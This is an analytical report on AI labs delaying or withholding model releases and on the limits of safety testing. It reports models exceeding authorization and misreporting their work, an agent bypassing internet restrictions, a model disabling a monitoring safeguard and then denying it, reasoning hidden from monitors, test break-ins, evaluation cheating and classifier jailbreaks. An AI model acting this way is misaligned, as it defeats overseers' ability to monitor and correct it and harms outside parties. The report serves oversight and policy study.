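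Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes pointed to real errors in the simulation. A plausible defence of Astra is therefore that it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nothing was real, which would make the result weaker evidence of its behaviour elsewhere. AISI was unsure how much this mattered, and noted that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking it.

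OpenAI's and AISI's tests probably produced different results because they gave Astra different ways to cheat. The decoy test let it cheat within the test system, which was close to what had gone wrong in July. AISI's test let it cheat by a longer route, through other people's software. Astra may have learned to avoid the first kind of shortcut without learning the general rule behind it. If so, OpenAI used the weeks before launch to fix the failure it knew about, and AISI found a related one.

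### Limits on access

OpenAI launched Astra first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers in the following days. Initially, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. A wider group of approved defenders was to get this access later under a setting called Daybreak Blue.

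In cybersecurity, these limits had a much larger measured effect than the improvement in the model's own refusals. Under the ordinary settings, Astra completed 2.4% of test requests to write a demonstration attack, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. Astra therefore still had the abilities that made it Critical, and the launch's safety depended heavily on OpenAI giving the right people access to them. Someone who stole an approved account could also use them, so individual members must turn on stronger account security.

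As with Sora's upload limits, OpenAI needed more time for the classifiers and monitoring that enforce the restriction for everyone else than for the restriction itself. The company expected these to interrupt some legitimate work at first, including tasks unrelated to security.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI was still dealing with the aftermath of July when new problems arose. On September 20 an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, and by September 25 it had also paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), instead linked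 the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reported that the model had fallen short on safety. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) gave October as the expected release date and attributed the decision to internal tests.

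OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. The second problem suggests that the model sometimes gave a misleading account of its actions, which would make it harder to notice when it had exceeded its scope or authorization. OpenAI did not say in its statement how often either problem occurred, or whether the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra or had merely failed to improve enough.

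GPT-6 Astra was already in public use when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. On the same day, AISI published its finding that GPT-6 Astra exceeded its instructions in simulations, a fault similar to the one that led OpenAI to withhold the newer model. If GPT-6.1 Astra was clearly worse, withholding it protected users from a new risk. If the two models were about equally prone to the problem, OpenAI had raised its standard for new models while leaving the old one available under its existing safeguards.

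The decision is still stronger evidence of restraint than most earlier delays. The model was only weeks from its expected release, and the only reason OpenAI gave was the model's behaviour, which the company had found in its own tests before the public used the model. OpenAI was not forced to act by an outcry, as Microsoft had been with Recall, though the summer's incidents had put it under close scrutiny.

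### Delayed or scrapped

News reports differed on whether OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra or delayed it, sometimes within a single article. Hale (2026) was headlined *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, but its summary said the model "likely faces delays". Gizchina's headline said OpenAI had dropped the launch, but its summary described the model as delayed.

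On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described the earlier version as scrapped. A day later, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was "holding back models like GPT‑6.1 Astra" when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which sounds more like a delay.

GPT-6.1 Astra can reasonably be described as either skipped or delayed. OpenAI never released a version with that name, much as Meta skipped the 34B model of Llama 2, but customers waiting for an improved Astra in October got one in November. If GPT-6.2 is treated as the same product, it arrived between 17 and 47 days late, depending on which day in October OpenAI had in mind. This count makes most sense if GPT-6.2 is a corrected GPT-6.1, but Bloomberg's report describes it only as a new version.

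The pause in training may partly explain why OpenAI did not simply announce a later date. Developers usually correct this kind of behaviour with further training, but OpenAI had just stopped training its most capable models with tools, so it could hardly promise a repaired model before it knew when it could resume.

OpenAI staff were using another 6.1 model, GPT-6.1 Sol, by October 3, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them*. The same article reports that on October 6 the already released GPT-6 Astra removed a monitoring safeguard during an internal coding task and then denied it. OpenAI found no outside parties affected, and it changed its internal checks to block attempts to disable monitoring.

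### New rules for the next models

Bloomberg reported on November 17 that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. Bloomberg called the pause brief, but it had begun by September 25 and so may have lasted several weeks. The length of the pause matters less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for later models, since OpenAI has not disclosed how much of that model's training came after the pause.

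In its November 18 post, OpenAI said it now required safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. At each stage, OpenAI assesses the safeguards along with the model, because a model that is safe in a sealed test environment may not be safe with access to an employee's files.

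The company also has its strongest models try to escape the sealed environments, reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. This addresses the failures of July and September more directly than another round of jailbreak tests would. However, working offline makes tests less realistic. AISI had given its agents live internet access so that their working conditions would be more like those of a human attacker. A model trained offline must also eventually use the real internet for the first time, and its mistakes there can affect outsiders.

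OpenAI acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases, though reviews scheduled from the start may not show up as delays. The requirements do not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra fixed its predecessor's faults. The improvements Bloomberg reported at launch were in documents, spreadsheets and complex professional work. OpenAI's claim that the model follows directions more closely was about the files it produces, not whether it stays within the limits of its authority.

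## Anthropic's postponed releases

Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022, four years before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei worried about the consequences of releasing Claude and decided to keep testing it internally. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

The delay was partly for testing, but Amodei also wanted to avoid starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He later told TIME that he suspected he had been right to wait, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

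Fixing a fault found in testing benefits users whatever other companies do, but waiting to avoid a race helps only while competitors also wait. OpenAI did not wait, and the race began anyway. TIME thought Anthropic's decision to wait had probably cost it billions of dollars. Many people in AI safety took the decision as a sign that Anthropic would put safety before money, which gave the company a reputation for caution. OpenAI later weighed the same risk of a race before launching GPT-4 and decided not to wait longer.

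### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic held back another model, this time because of its capabilities. On April 7 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not plan to release it to the public. The company described "a step-change in vulnerability discovery and exploitation". With little human help, the model could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them. According to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026), it scored 0.83 on the hacking benchmark CyberGym, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous frontier model, and 100% on Cybench, another hacking benchmark.

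Anthropic gave the model to a small group of cyber defence partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had an equally good tool. The delay was therefore partly meant to give others time to prepare, much like the "violet teaming" that Aviv Ovadya had proposed after testing GPT-4.

Much of the early evidence of the danger came from Anthropic. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said he was taking the company's word for it, which he thought was reasonable because Anthropic had publicly identified many bugs and persuaded the largest technology and security firms to cooperate, so a false claim would soon have backfired. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute criticized Anthropic because it had not compared Mythos with conventional tools for finding flaws or published how often the model raised false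 alarms.

Both omissions make it harder to judge how useful Mythos was to defenders, who lose time checking reported flaws that turn out not to exist. The omissions matter less for judging how dangerous the model was, because a working attack proves that the flaw is real.

Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason to limit access. R&D World argued that a shortage of computing power had probably influenced the decision. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped subscribers from using Claude through some outside agent software. Its chatbot had been down for about 27 hours over the previous 90 days (98.73% uptime), and a popular new model would have added to the strain. This evidence is circumstantial, but it suggests that Anthropic might not have been able to offer Mythos to everyone in April even if the model had been harmless.

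### How long Anthropic waited

Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public on June 9. In October, Amodei wrote on X that the company first had models of this class in February and waited to release them until stronger cyber safeguards were in place. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei was replying to a critic and listed the delay among nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially.

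The wait was between 101 and 128 days counting from February, depending on when in the month the model was ready, or 63 days counting from the April announcement. As with GPT-4, the longer count probably includes ordinary work.

Amodei estimated that Anthropic lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Partners who began using Mythos in April therefore had about six months to repair their software before a similarly skilled model existed elsewhere. The benefit depends on how many flaws they fixed in that time.

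Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, even though Anthropic had withheld the model from the public.

### Fable 5 and its suspension

The June release came in two versions. Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 to the public and restricted access to Mythos 5. Fable's safeguards included classifiers meant to block requests for help with hacking.

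Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic also quietly downgraded certain requests, then changed course within two days of the launch after criticism. When users cannot see a safeguard, they cannot tell whether an answer is poor because the task was too hard for the model or because the company intervened. Outside testers would have the same difficulty.

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to both models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The order seems to have affected more than foreign users. The Next Web wrote that the White House had "shut it all down", and the administration later spoke of letting Fable come back online.

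Its condition was that Anthropic fix a "jailbreak" that got around the classifiers. In *AI #173*, written on the seventh day of the suspension, Mowshowitz argued that no such fix was possible. A model that can write secure code has to understand how attackers break insecure code, so a request for help securing code can closely resemble a request for help attacking it. Anthropic could stop trying to block such requests or take away much of Fable's ability to program. He did not believe a classifier could distinguish the requests precisely enough to avoid both outcomes.

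He may be right about requests judged only by their content. Developers can also consider who is asking, as OpenAI later did when it reserved GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities for approved defenders. But developers must still judge everyone else's requests by their content, including any that disguise an attack as a repair.

Within days of the launch, someone found a jailbreak that got around the safeguards Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening. How serious this failure was depends on what an attacker could have done with the jailbreak, which remains unclear. More testing might have exposed it sooner, but if Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic could not have removed it without making the product much worse.

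Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* asked why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous, and why it then resisted a government that was restricting it. Anthropic's answer is that it withheld the model while the safeguards were too weak and released it when it considered them strong enough. The government objected to Anthropic's judgement that the safeguards were sufficient.

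The suspension lasted at least a week. It should not count towards the delay, because it began after the launch and the government imposed it.

### The launches postponed in November

On November 30, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on slowing AI development and a sequel to his September essay. He wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing "to hold it back when something looks wrong". He also disclosed that Anthropic had been holding back models itself.

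The headlines did not agree on what the company had delayed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described a postponed release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report, described a postponed training run. Anthropic had postponed both, and had added a waiting period for its own researchers:

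| Measure | What it delays | Length | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponed launches | Use of some new models | Not reported | Safeguards too weak to prevent misuse |
| Postponed pretraining | Creation of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better protection against theft, and better alignment |
| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model to make later models more capable | 14 days after training | To slow the process by which AI improves AI |

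Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* gives the reason for the postponed launches. A CNN report carried by Scripps News adds that the delays affected internal as well as commercial launches, and that Amodei called the delays costly.

Little else is known about these launches. CNN, Axios and the Associated Press covered the essay, but none named a postponed model or gave its planned release date, the length of its delay or a test result. Zuckerberg's brief statement at least named the product, Muse. Without the names of Anthropic's postponed models, outsiders cannot later check whether they were released or what Anthropic had changed by then.

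CNN's report that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models is too broad, because the company had released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Tech Trenches describes a narrower hold on some newer models until the classifiers that detect misuse improve. If so, Anthropic was in much the same position as in the spring, with a finished model and no adequate filter for it. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 may also have come out later than planned, but there is no public evidence either way.

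In August, Anthropic published a risk report on an unreleased model code-named "Model 2". The model was stronger than Mythos 5, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic wrote that it had no current plans to release the model externally, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 may not be among the postponed launches Amodei meant, since Anthropic may never have planned to launch it.

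### The postponed training run

Amodei said that no security incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the training delay. Daily Sabah quotes his promise to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

Mathur describes how Anthropic was using the time. It had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was replacing outside software with its own. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mathur does not report how serious these issues were, so the number is a better indication of how extensive the search was than of how much danger they posed.

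Some of this work is more useful before training than after. Anthropic was improving its pretraining data and the exercises it uses for reinforcement learning. By launch, it is too late to change the pretraining data, as it was for gpt-oss. Stronger protection against theft is also most useful if it is in place before the model exists.

Anthropic had already told investors about the delay. In a document filed on October 26, before selling shares to the public, it said it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". The blog Tech Trenches, which found the disclosure, saw the November essay as the same fact presented to a new audience. But it believed Anthropic really had postponed something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The filing is better evidence than the essay, since it listed the safety measures as a commercial risk and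 Anthropic had little to gain from inventing one, but it does not establish the original date.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic's rate of progress supports his view. METR, which had reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of lost progress in late 2026 would equal about 12 weeks of progress in 2025. The actual loss is probably smaller, because researchers can work on other parts of the next model while they wait.

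Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day the essay came out. Tech Trenches points out that funds tracking certain stock indexes had to buy the shares that day, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to Amodei's announcement.

Nobody yet knows how the training delay will affect customers. Anthropic could launch the next model six weeks late or make up some of the time in post-training, so the six weeks should not be added to the length of any postponed launch.

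### Employees' doubts

Six days before the essay, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

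The sources described two technical problems. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat, including by getting around safety measures. Researchers rely on models' written reasoning to catch this behaviour, but the most advanced internal models sometimes leave out their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. One researcher feared that models smarter than their makers would be able to trick them.

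These claims are difficult to check because the sources were anonymous, "many" employees could mean a small share of the staff, and the article contains no test results for the models. OpenAI's published tests make the monitoring problem more credible, since a monitor that read only GPT-6 Astra's reasoning missed most of its deliberate errors. If the unreleased models are more capable, as the sources said, it may well be worse for them.

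According to Mills, people at both companies had discussed reserving future frontier models for internal use. Asked about the concerns, an Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models. This is an unusual concession for a developer because it limits how much credit the company can claim for postponing a launch.

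### The risks of internal use

Postponing a launch is most effective against misuse by customers, because someone who wants to attack a hospital's computers with a new model cannot do so without access to it. The remaining danger is that outsiders break in or steal the model, as the unauthorised access to Mythos shows, so Anthropic must also secure its models during any long delay.

Postponing a release does much less to protect against harmful actions that a model takes by itself. Fewer copies run, and skilled staff can watch them, but they may also give the model access to source code and internal systems that customers would not have. Staff also switch off safeguards for some tests. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU. Google later disclosed that its Gemini AI had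 broken into three companies during a test in May. It guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two.

None of these break-ins required a public launch. They were rare among the runs Anthropic reviewed, and Daily Sabah reports that such incidents have had no significant consequences so far. But the same model might do more damage with wider permissions, and a company that extends testing as a precaution also gives the model more opportunities to misbehave.

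A developer can also use a model to build the next one while its launch is delayed. Anthropic said in its August report that staff used Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation. METR attributed around 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the company's own use of AI, according to Tech Trenches, although Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A model with a hidden fault could write faulty code for its successor's training or produce bad training data long before any customer uses it. One analyst told Axios that Anthropic would probably reach human-level AI first if competitors slowed down and Anthropic did not also pause internally.

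Postponing a launch removes one source of risk, but it might add others by changing how the developer uses the model internally. Developers use their released models internally too, but one that serves fewer customers has more computing power for its own research, and a model kept internal for a year goes that long without outside scrutiny. The public discovered Fable's jailbreak and its hidden downgrades within days. Anthropic published a risk report on Model 2, which partly makes up for this, but readers of the report cannot try the model themselves.

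The more sensible conclusion is that internal use needs its own safeguards and delays. OpenAI's rules for models at the Critical level already apply during development. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small step in the same direction. It applies after the company trains any model that "advances the frontier", and Amodei described it as an experiment. During those two weeks, researchers may use the model for alignment, security and safety work but not to make future models more capable. This gives them a chance to notice a serious fault before the model influences its successor.

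A two-week wait is short, however. If Anthropic trained a new frontier model every six months, the wait would cover about 8% of the time between models. A fault that takes a month to appear would still reach the research the wait was meant to protect. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

The boundary is also hard to enforce. Better monitoring software, for example, may help researchers build more capable models as well as safer ones, and Anthropic decides how to classify each project. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company is checking the 14 days or publishing a record of what the model did during them. Outside evaluators embedded in the company could do this. Anthropic has promised such evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were withholding some of the access this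 implied, partly to protect their intellectual property.

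## How much testing the extra time bought

Developers disclosed more about most earlier delays than Anthropic did about its November postponements, but rarely enough to work out what the delays achieved. A dash in the table means the information is unknown, though the developer did not necessarily keep it secret.

| Case | Extra time in days | Testing disclosed | Safeguards added | Measured change | Not disclosed |
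|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 195–225 from end of training | 50+ outside experts, 10–40 hours each | Refusal training, abuse classifiers | 82% fewer forbidden answers than GPT-3.5 | Staff hours, date of the last change |
| Llama 2 34B | Never launched | 350+ red teamers for all four sizes | — | None for the 34B | Hours spent on each size |
| Gemini Ultra | 64 from announcement | 164 employees, about 1,400 queries or conversations; 170 outside users | Corrections after red teaming | No rates for the earlier and later versions | Names and findings of outside groups |
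| Recall | About 300 | Volunteers, for about five months | Encryption, protected memory, off by default | — | Time spent on ordinary faults |
| Sora | 298 from preview | 15,000+ videos by red teamers | Filters, watermark, upload limits | No rates before and after | Number of red teamers |
| Advanced Voice Mode | About 30; 78 from demonstration | 100+ outside red teamers, mostly before the delay | Preset voices, voice-matching classifier | Refusals to identify a speaker up from 83% to 98% | What changed in the extra month |
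| gpt-oss | 18–22 | Training for misuse, three outside reviewers | None known | None known | Which tests fell within the delay |
| Muse | "Several months" | — | Separate virtual computers, supervising agent | — | Original date |
| Claude Mythos class | 63 from announcement; 101–128 from February | — | Classifiers against hacking requests | — | Day the model was ready |
| GPT-6 Astra | At most 27, or 45 counting from July | About 200,000 processor-hours of automatic search, four outside companies | Monitoring, restricted hacking abilities | 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks refused, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Original date, outside companies' hours |
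| GPT-6.1 Astra | Never launched under that name | — | — | — | How often it exceeded its authority |

The number of days is a poor guide to the amount of safety work. Recall and Sora both took about 300 days, but Microsoft spent roughly half of that time rebuilding Recall's security, while OpenAI was still building a faster version of Sora for much of it.

The measured changes are also hard to attribute to the delays. The comparisons in the table are with older models or, for Advanced Voice Mode, with an undated early version. To show what a delay achieved, a developer would have to run the same test on the version it had when the delay began and on the version it launched. OpenAI may well have such figures for GPT-4, since it built its automatic safety tests partly to compare snapshots of the model during training.

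### Hours of testing and hours of use

Total hours give a better idea of the testing effort than days do. By Murgia's figures, outside experts tested GPT-4 for 500 to 2,000 hours in total. If 100,000 people had each tried the model for 15 minutes on launch day, they would have used it for 25,000 hours, 12 to 50 times as long as the experts. If their use had been spread evenly over the day, they would have passed the experts' total within half an hour to two hours.

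The 100,000 figure is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a popular AI product. Sora 2's app had a million downloads in its first five days.

An hour of expert testing, however, is far more likely to reveal a dangerous ability than an hour of ordinary use. Most people who tried GPT-4 that day presumably wanted help with an email or some code, and would have come across a dangerous ability only by accident. If one hour in 1,000 went to deliberate misuse, there would have been 25 hours of it on the first day, and misusers would have needed 20 to 80 days to match the experts' total. On that assumption, the red team's testing was reasonable preparation for the first weeks after launch but not for the first year.

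Developers now also use a great deal of computer time for testing. When OpenAI opened a preview of the GPT-5.6 models, it reported that it had already used more than 700,000 processor-hours to search automatically for jailbreaks. A search of that size takes less than three days on 10,000 processors. A company with enough computers can therefore do this kind of testing without delaying a launch, and a long delay is not evidence that it did more of this testing. OpenAI also kept testing during the preview, so staging the rollout gave it some extra time.

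### What a clean result can rule out

The hours spent on testing don't measure what testers can conclude from it. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$, which drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3. In the best case, where testers find no failures in *n* trials, they can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is at most about $3/n$.

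| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 200 |
| 54,218 | About 1 in 18,000 | 55 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

Sora's red teamers did find failures. But even if all of their roughly 15,000 videos had been harmless, the product could still have failed up to 200 times in a million uses.

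OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' tasks with GPT-6 Astra. Its monitor never gave the model the highest severity rating, which is for actions that form part of a broader harmful plan. This is reassuring if the monitor would have recognised such actions, but it can't rule out a rate of 55 per million tasks.

Halving the upper bound on a failure rate takes twice as many trials without a failure. The main round of red teaming for Sora covered about 15,000 trials in about three months. At that pace, the three million trials needed to lower the bound to one in a million would have taken 50 years. Automated tests are much faster, but a few more weeks of human testing will rarely reveal a one-in-a-million failure.

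In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injection attacks, up from 96.23%. Even at the higher rate, about 2,100 of every million attacks would succeed.

### Why red teaming is not a random sample

The formula assumes that each trial is a random draw from the ways people will use the product. Red teamers do not choose trials that way, so the bound can be too high or too low.

An upper limit on the failure rate, estimated from red teaming that found no failures, can be much too high for ordinary use, because red teamers are trying to make the model fail. If 15,000 attacks all failed, that would be much stronger evidence of safety than 15,000 everyday requests without an accident. For the same reason, the failures that red teamers do find don't show how often the model would fail for the public.

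The bound can also be much too low. Testers reuse ideas, so their attempts are not independent. Suppose 15,000 attempts consist of 300 variations on each of 50 ideas, and all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together. The testers have then in effect run only 50 trials, and the bound rises from 0.02% to 6%.

Testers also overlook things that users will try. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI acknowledged that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies were already thinking about. Some users publish the tricks that work, so one that almost nobody would have found alone can reach thousands of people within a day.

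Extra time is therefore most useful when developers don't just run more of the same tests. They can invent new kinds, as OpenAI did when it planted decoys for its models after the break-in at Hugging Face. After it finished training Astra, OpenAI also wrote two tests of how the model reacts to blocked commands and access warnings, so Astra could not have been trained on them.

Developers can also use the extra time to fix the problems they find and test the fixes. Meta did this repeatedly with the Llama 2 chat models, and OpenAI did it with Sora's filters. After a fix, trials on the old version no longer count in full towards a bound on the new version's failure rate. Fixing a problem is still a better use of a month than measuring a known failure rate more precisely.

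Some of the extra time goes to work other than testing the model. During its two-week training pause in 2026, OpenAI red-teamed its own research environments. This may protect outsiders while the company tests a model, but it reveals little about how the model will behave for customers.

### Forecasting rare failures

Developers can also get more information out of a small test. An ordinary test records only whether the model failed on each prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, which is how likely the prompt is to make the model fail. A prompt that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, even though a single try would almost certainly look safe.

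Much of the danger comes from the few worst prompts, and the more prompts people send, the worse the worst one is likely to be. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, found that this growth follows a regular pattern. They convert each probability *p* into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. If $\psi_n$ is the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, then for large *n* roughly

$$\log(1/n) = a\,\psi_n + b$$

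They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger values of *n*.

Suppose, for example, that the worst of 100 prompts works once in $10^6$ tries and the worst of 1,000 works once in $10^4$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. According to the formula, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to about 2.7 for 10,000 and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then work about once in 60 tries, although a test that tried 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have found nothing.

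Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts for each. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the right answer 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were that close.

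The forecasts' average error corresponds to a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical method. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence.

The researchers also forecast the combined risk from many prompts that are each unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If people send 100,000 prompts and each has a 1-in-50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 86%. Forecasts based on 1,000 test prompts had an average error of a factor of about 20.

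For most of these results, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate directly, but real attackers would accept any useful answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers collected at least 100 answers to each prompt and checked them for a telltale word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time, but generating so many answers took much more computation.

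The method has other limits. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, while deployed models handle billions of queries a day. They also assumed that the test prompts resembled those people would send after launch, and did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers. A developer must decide in advance which behaviour to look for, so the method can't detect failures that nobody has thought of.

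Within those limits, forecasting makes the length of a delay less important, because a developer that already has a good set of prompts needs computing power for the forecasts more than it needs more time.

### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. GPT-4 was tested for six months, but testers had only days for o3, a new reasoning model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said the work had become less thorough and lacked resources. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* adds that the short deadlines applied to both OpenAI's own safety staff and outside groups.

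OpenAI replied that automated tests had made it more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Testing periods shrank from months to days, but the hours spent testing probably fell less sharply. Even GPT-4's busiest outside experts put in only about 40 hours over those months. The longer period did give OpenAI time to retrain the model using the experts' findings and let them test it again. That is hard to do in a few days, even with automation, which speeds up testing more than fixing the model.

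Outside evaluators' reports from 2025 and 2026 do not show a steady decline:

| Model | Tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | METR | One week before release |
| o3 (2025) | OpenAI staff and outside groups | Days |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | Four weeks before release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | METR | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Apollo Research | Three days |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | AISI | "Limited", length not given |

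METR said it had "relatively little time" to test o3, and less than it had for the earlier model o1, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. A few months later, METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release. OpenAI may have responded to the criticism or simply allowed more time for a more important model. The figures come from groups doing different jobs, so they are a rough guide at best.

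Because the testing period was short, AISI could not finish testing whether people can effectively monitor GPT-6 Astra while it works as an agent. AISI had found abilities that might help the model evade monitoring, but could not establish how useful they would be in practice.

The information a developer gives its evaluators can matter as much as the time it gives them. For GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI to answer a checklist of questions about the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

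Testers with good access may still not get a clear result. METR (2026) had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without safeguards and the model's full written reasoning. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested this way, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

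METR's estimate was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When it excluded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Another month with the same tasks would probably not have produced a robust estimate, because METR needed tasks that the model could not cheat on.

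### Testing one version and launching another

Extra weeks of testing are worth less if the developer changes the model afterwards. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tested checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model. A former OpenAI technical staff member called it bad practice to release a model "which is different from the one you evaluated", according to Outsource Accelerator. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

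That may be true of average scores, but the final model could still differ from the checkpoint in some rare but dangerous behaviour. Outsiders who have only the checkpoint can't tell whether it does. METR was in this position when it tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5. The developer can reduce the problem by rerunning its automatic tests on the final model, which it can do easily, but it would have to ask human red teamers to come back to repeat theirs.

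The tested version can also differ from what an attacker would use. OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse, such as biological weapons development, with specially trained versions of its models, which requires custom data and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that it had done this only for older, less capable models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a small reasoning model, gave such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Later that year, OpenAI did test a version of gpt-oss trained for misuse, so its priorities partly explain the shortage of such tests.

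### Models that recognise a test

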